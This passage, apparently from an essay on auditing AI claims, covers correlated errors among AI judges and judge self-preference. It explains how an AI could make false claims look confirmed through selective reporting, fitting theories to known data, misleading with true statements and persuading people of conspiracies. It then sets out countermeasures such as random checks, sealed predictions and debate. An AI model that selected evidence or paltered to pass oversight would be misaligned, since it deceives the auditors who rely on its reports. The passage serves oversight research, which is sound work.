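The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. A thousand judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

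Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. The correlation would probably be different on questions with a clear answer. Still, a loss of this size would change an auditor's decision. If one judge's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, nine independent approvals would raise the engineer's confidence from 20% to 99.98%. If the nine approvals are worth only 2.2 independent ones, they would raise it to roughly 73%.

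Choosing models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families. They studied false agreement, which occurs when two checkers both accept a false statement. If the checkers accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

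false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In this example, a moderate gain in accuracy reduces false agreement more than a moderate gain in independence.

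Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in real models. They read the models' judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

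They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing any correct answers, by extending the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues to two models. The researchers show both models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the check can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. In an example with 100 such pairs, two models accept the false statement in 10, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one, so the check detects 6 of the 10 shared errors. A model trained to be consistent will mostly make errors that the check misses.

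A detector trained on the models' internal activity caught more. Given one false and one true statement that both models had accepted, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, such detectors scored only 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they would be of limited help with a new kind of claim.

Many of the models in these studies are now a year or more old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If this trend continues, two future AIs will disagree less often, and an auditor will have fewer warnings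 of the errors that remain.

### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also affect how one model grades another, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, and that it underestimated stronger ones because it marked down correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself.

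Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough if it makes similar mistakes.

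A judge may prefer answers from its own model family simply because they are better, which makes favouritism hard to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Models from four families judged one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons, and no model judged its own. A simple calculation made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. After the correction, all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). Text from a judge's own family tended to be more predictable to that judge, which may account for much of the preference.

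In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges ranked the same answers. That average includes answers the judge wrote, so it doesn't separate a preference for the family's answers from a preference for the judge's own.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, compared judges with human raters and found no significant favouritism in any of the three families tested. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern of it either. Favouritism therefore seems to depend on the judges and the task. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors on each model against known answers, but an auditor can do this only for questions that somebody can already check.

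### A laboratory that checked its own discoveries

At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, one process both made claims and confirmed them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. They chose the targets from databases of compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Machine-learning models proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Other machine-learning models interpreted the X-ray patterns, and an automated fitting procedure confirmed the result. Since nobody had made most of the targets before, the software compared each product's pattern with one simulated from the predicted structure.

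Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none of them was new. Their main objection was that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for new ordered ones. In a disordered crystal, two elements share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. The database that supplied the targets contained no disordered compounds. When two elements scatter X-rays almost equally, the X-ray pattern may not show whether their atoms are ordered.

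The A-Lab's 41 successes were weaker evidence for its method than 41 independent confirmations would have been, because if its software tended to mistake disordered compounds for ordered ones, it could repeat that error for one target after another. Leeman and colleagues also criticised looking only for evidence that the target was present. They argued that a chemist who tries to combine three elements should first ask whether known compounds of any two of them, or leftover ingredients, would explain the pattern equally well.

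The A-Lab's researchers later went through the patterns by hand. *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software had been right in 36 of 40 cases and that the other four were inconclusive from X-rays alone. The researchers dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The amended article claims 36 compounds from 57 targets, and "novel materials" in its title is now "inorganic materials".

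So the critics were largely right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about what the A-Lab made, since Leeman and colleagues thought it had misidentified most of its products. The re-analysis is evidence against that view, because people can notice errors that software misses and outside reviewers examined the work. But it used the same X-ray patterns. In the terms of the engineer's table, it was a second laboratory testing the same consequence. Where X-rays can't distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one, even a perfect reading of the patterns can't settle the question, and chemists would need a different kind of measurement.

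## How a false claim can be made to look confirmed

The A-Lab's X-ray patterns were genuine even where its conclusions were doubtful. An AI can also produce a misleading report entirely from genuine results, through selection or accommodation. Selection means choosing evidence to suit the claim, by showing the auditor the test consequences that are known to hold and leaving out those that fail. Accommodation means shaping the claim to fit evidence already known. As with claims designed to pass tests, neither requires an intention to deceive.

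### Five results out of twenty

Suppose the AI's claim about the alloy has 20 consequences that the engineer could check. If the claim is true, all 20 hold. If it is false, each has an even chance of holding, independently of the others. She again gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. The AI's report describes five of the consequences. She checks those five herself, and they all hold.

If she had drawn those five at random from the 20, this would be strong evidence. A false claim would pass all five only once in 32 draws (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so the likelihood ratio would be 32. The odds would go from 1:4 to 32:4, and her confidence would rise from 20% to 89%.

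But suppose she had asked for five results, and the AI, which had already tested all 20 consequences, picked five that held. It can do this for a false claim whenever at least five of the 20 hold. Only 6,196 of the 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of passes and failures have fewer than five passes, so the AI can show five passes for 99.4% of false claims. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.994, or about 1.006, and her confidence stays at about 20%.

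The same calculation works for any number of results she might ask for:

| Results requested, all of which hold | False claims with that many to show | Confidence if the AI chose them | Confidence if she drew them at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | 20% | 89% |
| 10 | 59% | 30% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 25% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 2% | 92% | 99.99% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

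When the AI chooses which results to report, they start to support the claim only when there are more passes than a false claim would probably have. Ten genuine passes are weak evidence, because most false claims would have at least ten. When the AI reports all 20 results, it has no selection to make, so the last two columns agree.

The engineer checked the five results herself and every one of them is true, but she also has to ask how probable it was that the AI would show her five true results if the claim is false. Knowing which five it showed doesn't help. There are 15,504 ways to pick five consequences out of 20. If the AI is equally likely to pick any set that passes, the chance that it shows a particular set is 1 in 15,504 for a true claim and 0.994 in 15,504 for a false one, so the ratio is the same as before. On Mayo's account, this was not a severe test, because the procedure would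 almost certainly have produced five passes whether the claim was true or false.

The trouble comes from what the AI knew about the results when it chose the tests. If it had picked the five cheapest tests with no idea how they would turn out, they would be as good as five drawn at random. In an intermediate case, the AI has not run the tests but can guess each result correctly 80% of the time, and it picks five that it expects the claim to pass. A false claim then passes all five about a third of the time, and the engineer's confidence rises to about 43%.

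### When silence counts against a claim

Economists reply that a sensible reader should hold the missing results against the AI. Suppose a seller has a product with a quality score from 1 to 10, all equally likely. The seller can prove the score or keep quiet, but cannot fake it. If buyers assume that a silent seller has an average product, worth 5.5, every seller with a 6 or more gains by revealing the score. Buyers then realise that silent sellers have scores between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 reveal theirs too. That leaves scores of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 reveal theirs. Sellers with a 2 then do the same, and only those with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their score.

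On this argument, selective reporting reveals that a claim is false. An AI with a true claim and 20 passes would report all 20 if it could. If the engineer knows that it ran 20 tests and could have reported them all, she can infer from a report of only five passes that at least one of the other tests failed and the claim is false. In the earlier case, five results left her at 20% because she had asked for only five, so she could infer nothing from the missing results.

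Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties is needed to bring out all the relevant information when those parties can withhold facts but the reader can verify whatever they reveal. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the reader thinks strategically, knows what the parties want and is well informed about the relevant variables. If the reader is unsophisticated or poorly informed, even competition is not generally enough, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

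An auditor who is less able than the AI will often fail the requirement to be well informed. Suppose the engineer doesn't know whether the AI ran five tests or all 20, and thinks the two equally likely. An AI with a false claim can now show five passes and present them as the only tests it ran. Out of 1,000 such claims, the numbers would be roughly these:

| Claims | Number | Number with a report of exactly five passes |
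|---|---|---|
| True, five tests run | 100 | 100 |
| True, 20 tests run | 100 | 0 (the AI shows all 20) |
| False, five tests run | 400 | 12 |
| False, 20 tests run | 400 | 398 |

Of the 510 reports with five passes, 100 concern true claims, so her confidence is still about 20%. An AI that ran only five tests, all of which passed, has good evidence, but she can't use it because she can't tell that AI's report from the selected ones. To use it, she would have to find out how many tests were run.

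That is hard when the tests are computer simulations, which leave no trace unless someone logs them. It is even harder when the engineer doesn't know what the claim implies. She can notice that a report on an alloy omits the effect of salt water, because engineers know that salt water matters. But if the AI's theory implies something about a property no engineer has ever measured, she won't notice that the report leaves it out.

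Full disclosure also requires readers to be suspicious enough of what a sender leaves out. In laboratory experiments, people have tended to think too well of omitted information, so some senders still have reason to stay silent.

### Real studies, selectively shared

A reader can also reason correctly about every study she receives and still end up with a false belief. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled this using the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The scientists in the model compare a familiar option with a new one that is slightly better. They run trials, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Policymakers run no trials. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on genuine results but only those that happen to favour the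 worse option. The policymakers update rationally on everything they receive, but they can still become convinced that the worse option is better, even when the scientists reach the correct conclusion.

A propagandist of this kind depends on small studies, because their results are more often wrong by chance. Suppose a new treatment helps 55% of patients and the old one helps 50%, and researchers can test the new one on 1,000 patients. In a single large trial, the chance that fewer than half the patients improve is less than 1 in 1,000. If the researchers instead run 100 trials with ten patients each, fewer than half the patients improve in about 26 of them. A lobbyist could send a minister only those 26 trials, all properly conducted, and the minister would calculate that the treatment helps about 35% of patients.

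Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner point out that scientists have career incentives to run small studies, and so unintentionally supply the propagandist with material. In their model, policymakers do better when they hear directly from more scientists, especially if nobody counts the same study twice. They also advise watching for anyone who repeatedly uses the same few studies when others exist.

The policymakers in the model naively treat the propagandist's studies as if a neutral colleague had sent them. Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated reader would not, but she would also need to know how many studies existed. A policymaker can at least search the published literature for others. An AI that runs its own tests can be both the scientist and the propagandist, and outsiders may have no list of the tests it ran. It can also easily split one test into a hundred small ones.

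### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. Psychologists studied it in people well before they studied it in AI systems. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion in language models, traces the idea to research from 2017 and to older experiments showing that equivalent descriptions of the same choice can lead people to different decisions.

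*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments on how well an AI can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then discussed it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated their belief again. Fact-checks classed 91% of the theories as false. When the model was free to lie, it raised belief in the theories it argued for by an average of 11.9 points. When the researchers instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by 4.55 points.

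Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory. In many of these, it began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Even with the instruction, fact-checks rated 5.9% of the model's supporting claims as false. But belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims.

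Truth had an advantage under this rule, since the model lowered belief by 11 points when it argued truthfully against a theory and raised it by less than half as much when it argued for one. But checking each statement separately would not have fully protected these participants. When the model had been free to lie, the researchers reduced belief to below its starting level by having the model rebut its own false claims. A persuader that has told only the truth leaves no false claims to rebut, so a correction would have to supply the facts the persuader omitted.

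Current AI persuaders seldom mislead people with true statements alone. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made true but misleading statements in 37% of their conversations and false statements in 51%, compared with 25% and 49% for human persuaders. In only 51 of 3,563 conversations did persuaders make misleading statements but no false ones. Checking each statement would therefore expose most persuaders like these. However, an AI that expected an auditor to check every statement would have much more reason to stick to true ones.

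Telling people about selection seems to help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. One version also named the side the AI had been instructed to argue for. People who read that version knew what the sender wanted, which is one of the things Milgrom and Roberts's reader needs to know, but they could not learn from it what the sender had left out.

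A second AI that an auditor uses to check a claim can also be misled. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six real events. AI agents chose true fragments of news and arranged them to imply each rumour without stating it. In one case, the posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned a count of 13 people and, separately, hostages. The AI reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, although no fragment established them. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted or when an AI judge reviewed their reasoning. Each copy had read the same selected posts, so their agreement added little evidence.

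Some of these rumours may have been true, so the experiment measured how often models accept more than the evidence supports, not how often they end up with a false belief. When Hu and colleagues gave the models a separate assessment of whether any single post directly supported the rumour, the accuracy of their decisions improved by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. An auditor reading a report whose facts all check out can similarly ask which facts support the conclusion and which only seem to because she has assumed a connection between them.

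### Fitting the claim to the facts

An AI can also look for a claim that fits the existing evidence, rather than select evidence that suits a claim. Suppose ten test results for the alloy are already public, and a false theory has a 50% chance of matching each one by luck. On average, only one false theory in 1,024 will match all ten. But if an AI tries 5,000 false theories, and their matches are unrelated, there is a 99% chance that at least one will match all ten.

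If the AI then presents that theory, the engineer learns almost nothing from the perfect fit, because the AI would very probably have had a theory to present whether or not it had found the truth. She would learn much more from ten new tests run after the theory is fixed. A false theory would pass them all only once in 1,024 attempts, and ten passes would raise her confidence from 20% to 99.6%. The problem of false theories fitting by chance is much worse with an AI that can try thousands of theories in a day than with a human theorist, who might try a handful in a year.

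Prediction therefore seems to be better evidence than accommodation, but philosophers have argued about this since Whewell, who gave special weight to predictions, and Mill, who did not. Mill's side argues that whether a theory fits a fact depends only on the theory and the fact, not on when somebody thought of the theory.

Most scientists nevertheless feel that it matters whether the prediction came before the data. The survey *State of the field* describes a hypothetical scientist who already has her results and then announces them as a prediction. The philosopher Michael Gardner thought that this kind of lie would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". The survey suggests that the natural explanation for what is wrong with it is that she claims more support for her theory than she has. That explanation makes sense only if accommodating known data supports a theory less than predicting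 new data does.

The dispute partly depends on what counts as a prediction. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that the early literature commonly counted a fact as predicted only if nobody had observed it yet. Later philosophers asked instead whether the scientist had used the fact in building the theory. Mercury's orbit shows the difference. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that it departed slightly from Newton's laws, and had blamed a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, before Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the departure in 1915. This was not a prediction by the first definition, but the theory gave the right figure without any number that Einstein could have adjusted to match, so it was much more impressive than an explanation designed to fit the known result.

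The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained the difference by overfitting, which happens when a theory follows the accidents in its data as well as the underlying pattern. Suppose five samples of the alloy, bent one, two, three, four and five million times, have cracks of 2, 5, 5, 9 and 9 micrometres. A straight line comes within 1.2 micrometres of every point and predicts a crack of 11.4 micrometres after six million bends. An equation with five adjustable numbers can go through all five points exactly, but it predicts a crack of −18 micrometres, which is impossible. The second equation would have fitted any five measurements perfectly, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it.

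Hitchcock and Sober concluded that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. If the engineer can see that the AI chose a simple equation and tolerated some error, the fit to old data can be good evidence. When she can't see how the AI arrived at its theory, a successful prediction is useful because a theory that merely fit the noise in the old data would probably have failed. The prediction's success is therefore partly evidence about how the AI made the theory.

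Modern machine learning complicates this account, because some models fit noisy data exactly and still do well on new data. An exact fit therefore doesn't prove that a model will predict badly. *What is overfitting* (2021) connects the discovery of such models to the philosophers' debate. The engineer can't decide whether to trust or dismiss the AI's theory just from the fact that it is complicated and fits everything.

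Another philosopher, Roger White, argued that a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist has a reliable way of finding true theories. An archer who hits a target that was already there has shown some sign of skill, but if the target is drawn around the arrow after it lands, the arrow will be in the middle whether or not the archer can shoot. Similarly, a theory built to fit its data is guaranteed to fit, so the fit doesn't reflect on the theorist's skill in the same way. On White's view, a successful prediction supports the theorist's next theory as well as the one it came from.

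Dellsén, however, has found an advantage in accommodation. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to get it, and may adjust or even invent the data. When the data came first, nobody could have altered them to suit a theory that didn't yet exist. This matters especially when an AI both makes the prediction and runs the experiment. If it predicts that the alloy will survive a new test and then reports that it did, the engineer may learn less than she would if the AI explained old results from a laboratory she trusts. Ideally, the AI would commit to the prediction and somebody else would run the test.

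### Whether the AI had already seen the answer

Both definitions of prediction assume that we can find out what the theorist knew. Historians can often do this for Einstein from his letters and notebooks. An AI model is trained on a large part of the internet, and it may be impossible to tell whether its training data included a particular result.

Testing AI forecasters on old questions has the same problem, which researchers call temporal leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the model's training data run past that date, it may reproduce the recorded outcome instead of forecasting it.

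One way to detect leakage is to check whether the model does much better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. But a model may also do worse on later events because its knowledge is further out of date, so *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* distinguishes leakage from this effect. It also uses a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't depend on the model, such as what human forecasters predicted at the time, because harder questions after the cutoff could otherwise look like leakage before it.

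The cutoff itself may be unreliable. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites cases in which models gave specific information about events after their stated cutoff dates. A model that can search for documents may also see later information, because people can edit a web page after the date it carries. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), which examined 2,769 forecasts from three models, found that filtering search results by date did not solve this, since the dates attached to documents are often wrong. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain day does not work reliably either, because it can't reliably tell when it learned something. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares what models say they know about dated financial facts with what they can recall, and reaches a similar conclusion. An AI may therefore sincerely report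 that it didn't know a result when it did.

Even a modest chance of leakage can greatly weaken the evidence from a strict test. In the earlier bending test, only one unsound alloy in twenty passed, and a pass raised the engineer's confidence from 20% to 83%. Suppose instead that the AI "predicts" the outcome of a test that another laboratory ran last year, and there is a 30% chance that the AI had seen the outcome and fitted its claim to match. A false claim then matches the result with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 3, and the engineer's confidence rises only to 43%. With a 10% chance of leakage, it would rise to 63%.

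A stricter test can't make up for leakage. If the chance of leakage is 30%, no single result can have a likelihood ratio above 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, even if a false claim would almost never match without leakage. The engineer would need a result that didn't exist when the AI made its claim.

### A discovery with two claimants

A 2026 dispute shows how hard the question is to settle outside forecasting. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system with "only high-level direction" from its scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial system with distinctive repeats in its DNA, and biologists turned it into a tool for editing genes. The new system, called ART, has a long row of evenly spaced repeats that resembles part of CRISPR.

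Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Human scientists then found in the laboratory that when a virus carrying the repeats infects a bacterium, the repeats are copied into separate pieces of RNA. As of October, nobody knew what the system does, and nobody had shown that it could edit genes.

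Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist with a doctorate from the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing scientific knowledge and human direction had contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a Turkish report by Anadolu Ajansı, includes Anthropic's reply that it knew of no published work describing the system, did not train Claude on what users typed and did not give its biologists access to those records.

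The dispute is about how Claude came to notice the repeats, not about the repeats themselves, which other biologists can look for in the DNA. If Anthropic's account is right, the most likely route for leakage was closed, and two groups found the same pattern independently. If some of Mestre's results had reached Claude, its report would partly repeat his and would be weaker evidence that Claude can find things nobody has seen. An outsider can't tell which happened by examining ART, because the enzyme system would be the same either way. The relevant evidence is in Mestre's unpublished drafts and Anthropic's private records.

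A separate issue is how much human experts directed the work. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, who noted that four of the scientific paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. He thought such systems were good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Gustavo Sudre, of King's College London, gave the agents more credit because they had taken a broad instruction and judged for themselves what mattered in the data. Both could be right, since an expert can greatly narrow a search by choosing which database and which family of enzymes to start with.

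The number of candidates, 3,500, also matters to someone deciding how far to trust Claude's next biological lead. A search that large may turn up something striking even if most of its leads are worthless. The company did nothing wrong by announcing the most interesting one, but to judge how often Claude's leads are good, a reader would also need to know what became of the others.

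## Tests chosen by the auditor, by chance or by an opponent

An AI that chooses which tests an auditor sees can make a false claim look well supported, so the auditor may want to take that choice away from it. In mathematics, choosing tests by coin flip is sometimes enough, as a check devised by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds shows.

Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, gives a third, C. If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds's check takes about three million steps. The auditor tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a vector, or list, of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by the vector and A by the result, then compares the answer with C times the vector. If AB = C, the two always agree.

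A wrong product may also pass. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their product has rows (4, 7) and (10, 15), but the AI claims that it has rows (3, 8) and (10, 15). Subtracting the claimed product from the true one leaves an error matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). There are four possible vectors:

| Vector | A times (B times the vector) | C times the vector | Result |
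|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 1) | (11, 25) | (11, 25) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (3, 10) | Fail |
| (0, 1) | (7, 15) | (8, 15) | Fail |

If the AI picks the vector, it can pick (1, 1) and pass every time, but a vector chosen by coin flip reveals the error half the time.

A wrong product of any size passes a round at most half the time. Some row of its error matrix has a nonzero entry, say in the fifth column. Whatever the rest of the random vector is, changing its fifth entry from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row, so at most one of the two choices can hide the error. A wrong product therefore passes 20 rounds, each with a new random vector, less than one time in a million.

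An auditor who gave the claim a 20% chance of being true would be over 99.999% confident after it passed Freivalds's check 20 times. When the engineer allowed a 5% chance that the AI had designed its claim about the alloy to pass her tests, no number of passes could raise her confidence above 80%. Freivalds's check has no such limit, because a wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each time, even if somebody designed it to deceive the auditor. The only condition is that the AI commits to C before the auditor tosses the coin.

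### Questions the AI cannot foresee

With enough time, the auditor could have multiplied the matrices herself. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, let her check some claims that she could never work out on her own. She asks the AI a series of questions, chosen partly at random, and checks whether its later answers are consistent with its earlier ones.

For example, an AI might claim to know the total of a formula over every way of setting its 50 variables to 0 or 1, of which there are more than a quadrillion. The sum-check protocol lets the auditor test the total without adding up all the values, and a formula with two variables is enough to show how. The formula 2x + y + 3xy has the four values 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9, but the AI claims that the total is 10.

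1. The auditor asks the AI to add up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and leave x in the answer. The correct answer is 7x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1. These add up to 9, so the AI has to send something else, such as 8x + 1, which gives 1 and 9.
2. She picks a random value for x, say 5. The AI's formula gives 41, and the correct one would have given 36. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula can be right for at most one of the numbers she might have picked.
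3. The AI now has to defend 41 as the total when x is 5. She asks for a formula in y, and it sends 21y + 10, which gives 10 and 31.
4. She picks a random value for y, say 3. The AI's formula gives 73. She puts x = 5 and y = 3 into the original formula, gets 58, and knows that the AI's total is wrong.

With 50 variables, she needs 50 rounds and one calculation with the original formula. If she picks each number at random from the first million, and no variable in the formula is squared or raised to a higher power, her chance of accepting a false total is at most 50 in a million. But if the AI had known she would pick 5, it could have sent a false formula that was right at 5. The protocol also requires an exact claim, because the final step compares two numbers.

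*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to human checkers, who sometimes make mistakes. In its example, an organiser tests a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by checking its requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements and only one conflict, she has to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Freivalds's check and the sum-check protocol are far more efficient because at least half of the questions the auditor might ask would reveal even a single error.

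The organiser can also check too much. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If she misreads one correct entry in every hundred and rejects the schedule at the first apparent conflict, she will accept a perfect schedule 82% of the time after 20 checks but only 15% of the time after 190.

### What is lost outside mathematics

Nobody can prove that an unsound alloy must fail half of the engineer's tests. If its fault appears only in year 31, it may pass every test she can run this year, and choosing among them at random won't help. Random choice protects her against selection, as when she drew five of the AI's 20 results, but only among the tests that somebody has listed. The claim is also less exact than a number, so after a crack the AI could say the load was heavier than "normal service", unless the two sides had agreed beforehand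 what that meant.

Random sampling still gives the auditor a guarantee when the claim is about a large group of things she can sample. Suppose the AI says that a delivery of 10,000 girders is sound, when in fact 10% have a flaw that an inspection would reveal. If she draws 20 at random, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one flawed girder. Nobody can lower that chance by rearranging the girders unless they can foresee which ones she will draw. She learns nothing from the sample about flaws that her inspection can't detect.

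### Sealed predictions and late tests

The engineer can also have the AI seal its predictions before anybody runs a test. This prevents the AI from changing them afterwards and keeps the laboratory from favouring the expected result. Robert Hooke did something similar in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had found it first. He gave the solution two years later.

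A modern seal uses a hash function, which turns any document into a short code. The AI writes a document containing its prediction and a long random number, then publishes the document's code. The random number keeps anyone from finding the prediction by trying likely ones. After the test, the AI releases the document, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches. The AI can't substitute a better prediction, because finding a second document with the same code is practically impossible.

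The engineer can't tell from the seal how many other predictions the AI made. If she plans ten pass-or-fail tests, an AI could seal a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 possible sets of results and open only the one that came true. She should accept only one sealed document and insist on opening it whatever the results.

She can also devise new tests after the AI has committed to its claim. After three passes she was stuck at about 80% confidence, but passing five new tests would raise that to 99% if a claim designed to pass would survive each unforeseen test only half the time. An AI more able than she is may still predict which tests an engineer would think of. Drawing the loads and temperatures at random from a wide range makes the tests harder to predict.

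### An opponent who looks for failures

An auditor may not think of the test that would expose a false claim, but a second AI might. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. Each AI is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to look for consequences of the other's claim that turn out to be false, including the results that a selective report leaves out. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and it will not expose a mistake that both AIs share.

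Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and the other says one function will return a wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller parts until the dispute is about which version of a software library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues mathematically that a judge may need to inspect only a very small part of a debate, even when the problem is complex.

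In the newest large experiment with human judges, debate improved people's answers, but questioning a single adviser did not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know much about. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. One group then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. When people in this group chose again, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

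The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so part of its gain may only make up for an unlucky start. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was statistically significant. Together, the results suggest a real but modest benefit.

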